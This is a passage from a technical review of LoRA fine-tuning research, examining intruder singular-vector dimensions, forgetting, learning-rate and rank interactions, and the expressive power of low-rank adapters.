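Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-weight version of RoBERTa, on six classification tasks covering sentiment, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), duplicate questions, fact verification and two kinds of common-sense reasoning. They used ranks (r) from 1 to 64 and set α = 2r. They also analysed larger fine-tuned models that others had released: LLaMA-7B trained to follow general instructions, and LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics or code. The LLaMA2-7B models came from Biderman and colleagues' study *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024).

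In RoBERTa, adapters of rank 16 or below consistently produced intruders among the top ten singular vectors, while rank 64 produced few or none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds (ε) of 0.6 to 0.9. In the LLaMA models, intruders were still present at rank 256. On the mathematics data, they disappeared at rank 2,048, where the number of intruders varied with ε much as it did for full fine-tuning.

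That last result is weak evidence about the adapters people normally use, because a rank-2,048 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many trainable numbers as the matrix. Full fine-tuning on code also produced some intruders at the higher thresholds, though fewer in the model's top ten than LoRA did. When Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders over the whole matrix at ε = 0.5, the counts for LoRA and full fine-tuning on code looked very similar. They suggest that code differs more from the pretraining data and so requires larger changes.

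In the RoBERTa comparison between ranks, the learning rate changed along with the rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate fixed at 0.0024 and set α to 2r, so the scaling factor stayed the same while the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. When they varied the learning rate at rank 8 on MNLI, the entailment task, higher rates produced more intruders even though accuracy after five epochs was similar. Some of the apparent benefit of high rank may therefore come from the lower learning rate. The rank-64 adapters also scored three to four points below full fine-tuning on the two common-sense tasks, so they may have had fewer intruders there partly because they had learned less.

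Shuttleworth and colleagues anticipated the objection that their settings caused the intruders. They replied that they had taken these settings from earlier work and standard software, and that they had also found intruders in adapters trained by other people. Training at lower learning rates also converged more slowly and had difficulty reaching the best accuracy. These points give good reason to expect intruders in ordinary adapters, but they do not show that low rank causes them.

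Shuttleworth and colleagues followed individual matrices through training and found that the intruders' singular values grew gradually while their directions kept changing. Rank-8 adapters acquired more intruders when trained on more data, but at rank 1 the number levelled off. These results are consistent with an update that keeps building up in a few directions.

Multiplying B by A may encourage this. If A stretches one direction four times as much as another, and B does the same to the corresponding directions, BA stretches the first 16 times as much as the second. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues set all of A's singular values to 1, froze A, and trained only B. The number of intruders among the top singular vectors fell sharply.

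Adapters also tend to use fewer directions than their rank allows. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of a matrix's content. For RoBERTa on MNLI, full fine-tuning produced updates with an effective rank above 400. For a rank-768 adapter, it was above 100 with α = 2r but below 50 with α fixed at 8, a setting in which adapters of every rank had intruders. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, by Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, likewise found that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than their nominal rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

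Concentrating an update in fewer directions makes its top direction stronger for the same Frobenius norm. For example, an update of norm 4 has sixteen nonzero singular values of 1 if it is spread equally over sixteen directions, but a single one of 4 if it uses only one direction.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in every LoRA variant they tried on MNLI. One variant, PiSSA, starts its adapter from the leading singular vectors of W₀ and still produced many, probably because it is designed to change those vectors.

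### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Models with more intruders tended to forget more. The Spearman correlation between intruders and forgetting was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by either measure gives the same order. The number of intruders was only weakly correlated with test accuracy, at −0.34 for RoBERTa and −0.32 for LLaMA2-7B.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The p-values imply about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B. The RoBERTa ones came from different epochs of the learning-rate experiment at rank 8, so they were not independent. Training longer or at a higher learning rate makes the whole update larger, which could increase both intruders and forgetting without either causing the other.

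For this reason, Shuttleworth and colleagues also intervened on the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the intruder with the largest singular value σᵢ, with output vector uᵢ and input vector vᵢ, and changed its strength after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

λ is now the fraction of the intruder they keep, so λ = 1 changes nothing, λ = 0.5 halves the intruder and λ = 0 removes it. They measured forgetting by how well the model predicted text like its pretraining data. For RoBERTa, which learned by filling in hidden words, they hid words and scored its predictions.

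The table gives the percentage change in test accuracy and in forgetting, relative to the fine-tuned model before the intervention. The RoBERTa tasks are MNLI, QQP (duplicate questions) and FEVER (fact verification). The LLaMA2-7B datasets are MetaMath (mathematics) and Magicoder (code).

| Task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | Forgetting, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
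|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −2.7 | −13.7 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| MNLI | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −0.6 | −19.8 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| QQP | 1 | −0.4 | −28.9 | −1.6 | −34.1 | −4.4 | −35.8 |
| QQP | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −0.6 | −45.0 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| FEVER | 1 | +0.6 | −8.7 | −0.4 | −11.1 | −4.2 | −11.8 |
| FEVER | 8 | +1.3 | −9.7 | +0.7 | −13.4 | −1.0 | −15.3 |
| MetaMath | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −6.6 | −40.4 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
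| MetaMath | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −4.4 | −22.3 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| MetaMath | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | +1.8 | −25.2 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Magicoder | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −0.6 | −24.4 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Magicoder | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −3.3 | −8.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| Magicoder | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −1.3 | −10.2 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

Weakening the intruders reduced forgetting in every case, and mild weakening often had almost no effect on accuracy. On QQP at rank 8, keeping 70% of each intruder (λ = 0.7) removed a third of the forgetting with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stronger weakening could reduce accuracy considerably. On MetaMath at rank 16, the model lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3 and 6.6% at λ = 0.5. Shuttleworth and colleagues write that halving the intruders always lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by less than 2%, but on MNLI at rank 1 it fell by 2.7%. Accuracy sometimes rose slightly, but this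 may be noise, since the changes do not follow a steady trend as λ falls.

As a control, they applied the same scaling to a neighbouring singular vector from the pretrained matrix. Weakening this vector sharply increased forgetting and hurt task performance more than weakening the intruder did. So weakening just any strong direction does not produce the benefit. Strengthening the intruders by 50% greatly increased forgetting but barely changed task accuracy.

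This is good evidence that the intruders' strength affects forgetting. But the control weakens something the pretrained model depends on, whereas the intruders were added by the adapter, so it would be surprising if the control helped. A closer comparison would weaken the whole adapter until it loses the same amount of accuracy. At rank 1, weakening the intruder is nearly the same as weakening the whole adapter, because a strong intruder points almost exactly along the update (in the 100-dimensional example with λ = 10, its cosine with v is over 0.99). The rank-1 results may therefore show only that the adapters were stronger than their tasks required.

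### What does the intruder contribute to the task?

Shuttleworth and colleagues describe intruders as specialised to the fine-tuning task. If one encodes the new skill, it is puzzling that removing half of the intruder often reduces performance on that task so little.

One explanation is that the direction carries the skill but is stronger than it needs to be. A classifier is right as long as the correct answer scores highest, so halving a large lead would change few answers. This would also explain why strengthening the intruders did not improve accuracy. Forgetting depends on the probability the model gives each word, which can change with every small disturbance even when the top answer stays the same.

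Alternatively, the skill may lie mostly in the adapter's other directions. A rank-1 adapter has no other directions within the same matrix, and on MNLI keeping 30% of the intruder reduced accuracy by 8.3% at rank 1 but only 1.9% at rank 8. On MetaMath, the loss also shrank as the rank rose from 16 to 256, from 15.0% to 5.8% to 0.1%. On Magicoder, however, the rank-16 adapter lost the least.

Stronger interventions suggest that intruders carry some of the skill, at least at rank 1. Keeping only a tenth of each intruder reduced MNLI accuracy by 18.7%, from about 87% to about 71%. That is still far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, but the intervention left the adapter intact in every matrix without an intruder. Keeping a tenth also reduced forgetting slightly less than keeping 30% did. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, so adding an intruder slightly turns the others,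 and subtracting it afterwards does not turn them back.

The intervention is clearer evidence that intruder directions cause forgetting than that they encode the new skill. An adapter could learn its task by adding strong new directions, or learn it mostly by other means and produce those directions as a side effect.

### Training on one task after another

If each adapter adds intruders, training several in a row should make the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI, QQP, sentiment, the two common-sense tasks and FEVER, in that order. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. To measure how useful the rest of the network still was for a task, they retrained only the final classification layer and then tested the model on that task.

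LoRA matched full fine-tuning immediately after training on each task but lost more of the earlier tasks as training continued, particularly at low rank. At rank 1, performance on the first three tasks fell below that of the pretrained model with a retrained classification layer. Higher ranks stayed closer to full fine-tuning, and on MNLI they ended up forgetting less. Intruders accumulated in the LoRA models from task to task, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its original singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the same training recipe as before, so the low-rank adapters again had the higher learning rates.

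Shuttleworth and colleagues drew different conclusions from these experiments in the 2024 and 2025 versions of their paper. In 2024, they emphasised that LoRA models with intruders forget more than fully fine-tuned models of similar accuracy. But the results varied with rank, as adapters of rank 8 and 64 forgot less of the pretraining distribution than full fine-tuning did, while those of rank 1 and 768 forgot more. They attributed the result at rank 768 to overfitting, so by their account intruders were not the only cause of forgetting. In the 2025 NeurIPS version, they accept the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, and conclude that the forgetting it does cause is "vastly localized" to the intruders.

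### Independent measurements

Xie and Alanwar repeated the count on newer models, again using the top ten vectors and ε = 0.5. They trained rank-256 adapters with the same recipe on each model, and the share of weight matrices with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. In Qwen and Llama it was between 8% and 17%, compared with 0.5% and 0.0% after full fine-tuning on the same data. This confirms the difference between the two methods, but also shows that how often intruders appear depends heavily on the model, even with the same rank and settings.

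Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, also found intruders in RoBERTa models tuned with LoRA on six language tasks. They counted them differently because they consider the cosine test unsound. Renumbering a network's hidden units, and adjusting the next layer to match, changes a matrix's singular vectors but not what the network computes. In their example, swapping the two hidden units of a tiny network reduces the best cosine match to 0.74. This problem matters little in practice, since there is no obvious reason why training that starts from W₀ would renumber the units. Their own definition has the same problem, because renumbering can also move the subspace it relies on.

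That definition keeps only the leading singular vectors of W₀, enough to account for nearly all of its squared norm. A direction is an intruder if it lies almost entirely outside the space they span. This test is stricter than requiring a low cosine with each old vector. In the 100-dimensional example, 96 of the old vectors account for 99% of the squared norm, and their span contains about 97% of the squared length of the new top vector at λ = 10, so that vector is an intruder by the cosine test but not by the subspace test.

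By this measure, most of the LoRA update on the two tasks they examined in detail lay inside the pretrained subspace, though the part outside was not negligible and grew in later layers. This overlap does not by itself establish amplification, because the subspace is so large. In the models that Wang, Gu and Huang examined, the top two thirds of the singular vectors account for over 99% of the squared norm. A subspace of that size would also contain about two thirds of a random update's squared length.

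Their intervention is more informative. Removing the part of the update outside the subspace often, but not always, restored performance on other tasks. They also designed a fine-tuning method, VeFA, that only rescales the inputs to W₀, so it cannot add anything outside the space of W₀'s outputs. In one experiment, training an image model on satellite photographs lowered its accuracy on six other datasets by an average of 14.1 points with LoRA and 2.3 with VeFA. However, VeFA trained only a quarter as many parameters, so the subspace may not be the only reason for the difference.

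Studies disagree on whether full fine-tuning preserves a model's leading singular vectors. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning preserved them and changed the singular values little in most of the models examined, with larger changes mainly in models that combine vision and language. But Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions and found that the top singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the lower ones stayed very similar. The largest singular values grew, and the rest stayed almost the same. They concluded that full fine-tuning itself introduces new task-specific directions.

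The disagreement may come partly from how Si and colleagues compared the vectors. They matched each new vector only with the old vector in the same position, so an old vector that had moved down one place would look like a new direction. In the 100-dimensional example with λ = 10, the update inserts only one new direction, but comparing position by position gives cosines of 0.11 for the top vector, 0.22 for the next, about 0.66 halfway down and 0.97 for the last. The largest singular value quadruples and the others barely change. This is close to the pattern in LLaMA3-8B, so a few inserted directions might be enough to explain it. They would still be new directions at the top of a fully fine-tuned matrix, which Shuttleworth and colleagues rarely saw outside code. Comparing each new vector with all the old ones would show how many directions were new.

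## The view that training settings matter more than low rank

Shuttleworth and colleagues found the most intruder dimensions in the RoBERTa adapters with the lowest ranks, but those adapters also had the highest learning rates, and either could be responsible. Some researchers think training settings usually matter more than rank. They argue that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the adapter has enough capacity and a suitable learning rate and scaling. A related argument is that a strong new direction appears in the weights when training makes the update too large for the layer, whatever the update's rank.

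### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines published the best-known case that LoRA can perform as well as full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, with ranks from 1 to 512. At every rank they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, and they compared losses instead of benchmark scores. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

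Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA performs like full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and has enough capacity for the training data. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical text dataset contains about one bit of information per token. By these figures, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 3 million parameters, could memorise 6 million tokens, and a rank-256 adapter could memorise about 1.4 billion. Learning something general from a dataset should take less capacity than memorising it, but they could not say how much less.

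Their explanation of the first condition is the closest they come to a claim about mechanisms. A small training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' gradients. If these dot products are about the same in LoRA and full fine-tuning for every pair of examples, a little training will change the model's predictions in about the same way. The dot products are about the same when the adapter covers the layers with most of the parameters. But the argument applies only to small amounts of training, and equal predictions don't show that the circuits are the same.

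One difference remained after tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss worsened more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines thinks this is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which is harder to optimise than a single matrix. If so, low rank does not cause this difference.

### Reinforcement learning

The capacity condition is much easier to meet in reinforcement learning. Basic methods learn from one number per answer, reflecting whether the answer earned more reward than the model's other attempts. Thinking Machines estimate that this number provides about one bit of information. By that estimate, their training on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B,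 rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. On harder problems with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace, and both produced models that backtracked and checked their own work.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, got less favourable results. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.5% with a rank-32 adapter and to 44.9% with full fine-tuning. They also concluded that rank-1 adapters severely limit reasoning. However, the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have been undertrained. Yin and colleagues did vary the learning rate in separate tests, and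 report that the results supported their conclusions.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a problem at the other end of the range. They trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems, with α fixed at 32 and the same learning rate for every rank.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

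Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed, so the lowest ranks did at least as well, while the highest ranks failed almost completely. Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the discrepancy to the combination of training settings and accept that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which training collapses. They tested two settings. More attempts per problem did not prevent the collapse at rank 256, and with larger batches, rank 64 collapsed too. But because they made only a single pass through the data, larger batches also meant fewer training steps. Their results are good evidence that rank and settings interact, but they do not show which setting caused the collapse.

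### Why LoRA needs a different learning rate

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines estimated that the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In very short runs the ratio seemed closer to 15, probably because the matrix B starts at zero and changes to the matrix A have little effect until B has grown. They had no good explanation for the factor of ten. A simple calculation predicts a ratio equal to the number of entries in the model's activation vectors divided by 2α, which would be 64 for 4,096 entries and α = 32.

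The ratio appears to depend on conventions. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) reversed the usual starting point, making B random and A zero, and did not divide the update by the rank. The best learning rate was then the same at every rank and matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. With the usual starting point and no division by the rank, their theory implies that the best rate is proportional to 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it. The theory assumes a single adapted layer and a simplified version of Adam, but their experiments on language, images and reinforcement learning agreed with it. Comparing ranks at one learning rate can therefore favour some ranks because of the scaling convention alone.

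*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* has a different explanation, which is that people set α too low and then compensate with a high learning rate. Suppose one training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB. The step changes the layer's weights by

(α/r)(BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA)

The first two terms follow the gradient. The third arises from changing both matrices at once and need not reduce the loss. Under Adam, ΔA and ΔB are each proportional to the learning rate η, so the first two terms grow with αη and the third grows with αη². Raising α therefore scales all three terms equally, while raising η increases the third relative to the other two. In experiments on Llama 3, raising α lowered both the best learning rate and the lowest loss reached in training. At the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 and grew roughly with √r.

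So the learning rate and α are not fully interchangeable. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' analysis, in which raising α and lowering the learning rate to compensate makes A change more slowly relative to its starting size. But they could not improve on α = 32, even though they used the same two datasets, and that disagreement is unresolved.

Most comparisons of LoRA methods have not been careful enough to settle such questions. *Learning Rate Matters* reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. It also tuned nine variants and ordinary LoRA, and their best scores were within one or two percentage points of each other. In one experiment, PiSSA needed a learning rate about ten times lower than LoRA's. This may help explain why PiSSA scored only 0.2% in the comparison by Yin and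 colleagues, who gave it the same learning rate as LoRA. They attributed the low score to a conflict between reinforcement learning and changes to the leading singular vectors.

LoRA can also be more sensitive to a poor learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts by safety, using 15 random seeds for each method. The best rate for LoRA was again ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. When each method was trained at four times its own best rate, LoRA lost 3.4 points of accuracy and full fine-tuning lost 0.2. The researchers had chosen these higher rates in advance, and full fine-tuning did better at them. An experimenter who set both rates too high by the same factor could therefore mistake a tuning problem for a limitation of low rank.

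### When a layer gains an intruder

Models with similar scores can have different weights, so the settings view needs a separate explanation of intruders. Xie and Alanwar provide one in their July 2026 preprint, where they calculate how strong an update has to be before a layer gains an intruder.

Let γ = α/r, and suppose we multiply a trained adapter's contribution by an adjustable factor s, so that the layer's weights become W₀ + sγBA. The adapter as trained has s = 1. Xie and Alanwar predict that an intruder appears when s reaches

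s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, so the denominator is the update strength. The numerator θ is the layer's critical strength, which depends only on the singular values of W₀. If s* is 2, the adapter's contribution can double before an intruder is expected. If s* is below 1, the trained adapter should already have one.

For a square matrix with n singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, the critical strength is given by

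1/θ = (1/n) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

where z is a number slightly larger than σ₁. The intuition comes from adding a rank-one update of strength θ in random directions. The new matrix's largest singular value is then approximately the z that solves this equation. When the update is weak, 1/θ is large, and the right-hand side can be that large only if z is very close to σ₁. As the 100-dimensional example showed, the new top vector follows the update's own direction only once its singular value is well clear of the old ones. The critical strength marks roughly where this separation begins.

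A layer is therefore more fragile if its singular values are small, or if many of them are close to the largest. Rank and learning rate do not appear in θ, so they affect fragility only by changing the strength of the trained update.

The sum is infinite at σ₁, so z has to be placed above it, and how far above is a choice. In the 100-dimensional example, placing z 1% above σ₁ gives θ ≈ 0.81. (The update in that example produced an intruder at 0.58 because its input and output directions were the same, whereas the formula assumes they are unrelated.) But moving z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changes θ from 0.06 to 1.10, and a prediction that sensitive would be almost meaningless. Real weight matrices were much less sensitive. Over the same range, θ typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five language models, and Xie and Alanwar had decided in advance to abandon the test if the factor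 exceeded 10.

### How well the threshold predicts intruders

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, including one without attention layers. For each of 9,840 weight matrices, they tried 25 values of s and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared among the top ten singular vectors. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of this value for 82% of the matrices, and for 81% of those in six adapters trained by other people. The formula also helped explain why intruders were much more common in Mistral than in OLMo-2. The typical measured threshold s* for the rank-256 Mistral adapter was 0.65, so most of its layers had already passed it.

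The 82% figure is less impressive than it seems because thresholds within one adapter tend to be similar. Predicting the adapter's median measured threshold for every layer was accurate to within a factor of two 83% of the time. That method requires the measurements it is supposed to predict, and it cannot identify the layers most at risk. The formula can help identify them, since its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds. Replacing θ with the largest singular value of W₀, the simpler condition suggested by Shuttleworth and colleagues, gave a higher correlation of 0.72 but was within a factor of two only 71% of the time. The formula is therefore better at estimating the threshold's size and slightly worse at ranking layers.

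Part of the error comes from matrices with a few isolated, very large singular values. The formula sets the threshold too high for them, because an intruder only has to rank in the top ten. Leaving out these outliers makes the threshold somewhat too low. The geometric mean of the two estimates was within a factor of two for 98% of the matrices, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, but it did just as well on the six outside adapters they had not used to choose it.

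One can compute θ before training, but not s*, because s* depends on σ₁(BA), which is unknown until the adapter has been trained. Any prediction made before training must therefore use an estimate of the update strength from an earlier run, and Xie and Alanwar have not tested whether an estimate from one model family works for another.

The more important evidence for the settings view comes from changing one setting at a time. The table shows rank-256 adapters for Mistral, trained on the same mathematics data with different learning rates.

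| Learning rate | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices with intruders | 0% | 3% | 27% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

Scaling had a similarly large effect. In a rank-64 adapter for Qwen, dividing α by √r instead of r raised the share of matrices with intruders from 1% to 66%.

When Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and α at 2r, increasing the rank from 8 to 256 raised the share in Mistral from 49% to 91%. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, but they used lower learning rates at higher ranks. Update strength can account for both results. In the Mistral adapters, it rose with rank from 0.72 to 1.14 times the typical critical strength. Low rank therefore does not determine whether an adapter has intruders, although the two studies used different models and nobody has repeated the RoBERTa experiment with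 a fixed learning rate.

### Concentrated and diffuse updates

Low rank could still matter by forcing the update into a few directions. Xie and Alanwar tested this with artificial updates of equal norm. Updates in a single random direction produced intruders in every matrix at almost exactly the predicted strength. Spreading the same norm over sixteen random directions produced intruders only at about three times that strength. Updates along the leading singular vectors of W₀ produced no intruders at any strength. An intruder therefore requires an update that is strong in one direction, and that direction must differ from the leading singular vectors of W₀.

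They use the same idea to explain why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the adapters' training data, the update to a typical matrix was spread over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Its strongest component outside the leading pretrained directions was only 0.005 times the critical strength needed to produce an intruder in Qwen, and 0.008 times in Llama.

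Diffusion probably explains only part of this gap. Concentrating 385 directions into one, with the norm unchanged, can increase the largest singular value by a factor of at most √385, or about 20. The Qwen update would then reach roughly a tenth of the critical strength and the Llama update about 15%, so intruders would probably still not have appeared. Full fine-tuning must also have made smaller changes than the adapters that crossed the threshold, or made them mostly along directions the layer already used strongly. Xie and Alanwar describe the norms as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with their figures unless alignment with those directions explains the rest of the gap.

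Full fine-tuning may also be less diffuse in reinforcement learning. Kazakov and Javat found that its updates had a much lower effective rank than those of DoRA and QuanTA, two structured adapter methods that trained less than 0.6% as many parameters. Ordinary LoRA's updates were even more concentrated, with an average effective rank of 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256. But the rank-256 adapter collapsed even though its updates were less concentrated than those of the rank-64 adapter, which worked, so concentration alone cannot explain the collapse.

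Better tuning does not seem to make adapters use their full rank. Awofeso and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each nominal rank and still found low stable ranks, which is some evidence that poor settings are not the only cause. They suggest that this concentration in a few directions is part of why LoRA works, since accuracy fell when the stable rank of the adapted weights moved too far from that of the base model.

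An adapter's weaker directions may also matter, even when a few directions dominate its singular values. *LoRA-Lens*, a study presented in 2026, measured what fraction of an adapter's rank carried a meaningful share of its overall strength. Across five models, this fraction fell during training from 1.0 to between 0.43 and 0.83. It fell two to three times more for value matrices, which determine what information attention copies, than for query matrices, which help determine which tokens it copies from. Yet on three of the models, the loss was about 30 to 350 times more sensitive to the parameters in B for value adapters than for query adapters. Reducing the rank of value adapters could harm performance, while reducing the rank of query adapters was safe.

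### Do layers past the threshold cause forgetting?

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the layers past the threshold cause most of the damage. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. As they increased the strength of 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value when the strength was between 0.8 and 2.3 times the typical intruder threshold. Adapters with higher thresholds could be strengthened more before perplexity rose that far, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

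This could mean only that stronger updates do more damage. To separate the two explanations, Xie and Alanwar strengthened a Mistral adapter either only in the layers predicted to be past the threshold or only in the others, adding the same total norm each time. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. They describe this as a 240-fold difference, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which rose by about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6. In Qwen, perplexity rose by 4.2 points in the first case and 2.7 in the second, and the ratio in Llama was also about 1.5.

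The comparison may understate the effect, because adding the same norm to the remaining layers pushed some of them past their thresholds too. But it also compares different layers, and those that cross the threshold first may be more important to the model for other reasons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the formula identifies sensitive layers than that intruders cause the damage.

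If the threshold matters in each layer separately, limiting each layer according to its own threshold should work best. Xie and Alanwar did this for Mistral by reducing α in the layers at risk. This cut the perplexity increase from fine-tuning by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, without hurting the model's performance on mathematics. But reducing α by the same amount in every layer worked about equally well. Halving the learning rate, without using the formula, kept the increase to 1.12, with mathematics scores at least as good.

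The formula was still useful for judging which model needed a weaker update. The Qwen adapter was typically at less than half its threshold, and halving its learning rate reduced an already small increase in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14 without improving its other scores. Xie and Alanwar accept that trying several learning rates could find a similar setting, though this would take extra training runs.

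## What a comparison of weights can show about mechanisms

The three views rely partly on different tests of sameness: whether an adapter's directions overlap with ones the pretrained matrix already uses, whether the pretrained singular vectors remain, and whether the losses match. None of these tests directly measures how the model computes its answers, which can stay the same even when the weights are very different, or differ when the weights are nearly identical.

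### The frozen weights are still there

LoRA never changes the pretrained weights W₀, but this doesn't show that it preserves the model's mechanisms, because the adapter can still cancel what W₀ does. For example, subtracting W₀'s largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is a rank-one update that completely removes the layer's strongest response.

With enough rank, an adapter can replace everything the network does. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved this for fully connected networks, which consist only of weight matrices, biases and a simple nonlinearity called ReLU that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a frozen network has L layers and a target network has K layers, where K divides L, and both have D units in every layer. For almost any choice of weights in the two networks, there are adapters of rank R that make the frozen network compute exactly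 the target's function if

R ≥ D × K/L

The frozen weights can even be random. Without the nonlinearity, a network is a product of matrices, and rank-R adapters on L layers can change that product by a matrix of rank RL. To handle the ReLUs, Zeng and Lee also make the biases in most layers so large that no ReLU there receives a negative input. Those layers then act as a single linear map, which the adapters can turn into one layer of the target. The adapted network therefore has the target's mechanism, even though it still contains every frozen weight.

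The theorem requires far more rank than people normally use. In a network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep, rank 128 is enough to imitate a one-layer target, but a 32-layer target needs rank 4,096, which is no restriction. At rank 16, the frozen network would need 256 layers for each layer of the target. At the required rank, the adapters hold about twice as many trained numbers as the target has weights, enough to store the whole target. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, Zeng and Lee proved that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough, or rank 2,048 for an embedding size of 4,096. Their proof leaves out skip connections, which ordinary language models use to add each layer's input to its output.

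A rank-16 adapter has too few parameters to turn one language model into any other of the same size, and the theorem does not imply that it could. The theorem also proves only that suitable adapters exist, and training may not find them. The required rank is lower when the target is close to the frozen network, as measured by the rank of the difference between each target layer and the product of the frozen layers that replace it. If that difference has rank 64, four layers with rank-16 adapters are enough. In small experiments with networks 16 units wide, a four-layer network could match a two-layer target almost perfectly at rank 8, as the formula predicts. At lower ranks, adapters trained by gradient descent did better than the ones built for the proof, so for networks with nonlinearities, the rank given by the formula is sufficient but may be higher than the task needs.

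Replacing one circuit takes a much lower-rank update than replacing a whole network, since even a rank-one update can make a layer respond to a different input direction. The theorem therefore shows that an adapter can, in principle, replace a mechanism while the pretrained weights stay frozen, but it doesn't show how often ordinary adapters do so.

### Different weights, same function

An adapter's two matrices have no fixed meaning when taken separately. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

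BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

so replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the model unchanged. At rank 2, let b₁ and b₂ be the columns of B, and let a₁ᵀ and a₂ᵀ be the rows of A. Then

b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ

On the left, the adapter's second component adds the direction b₂ to the layer's output; on the right, it adds b₁ + b₂. Deleting the second component to find out what it does therefore gives a different answer in each case, even though the complete adapters are identical. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that, depending on the choice of G, deleting one component can change BA by any amount at or above BA's smallest nonzero singular value.

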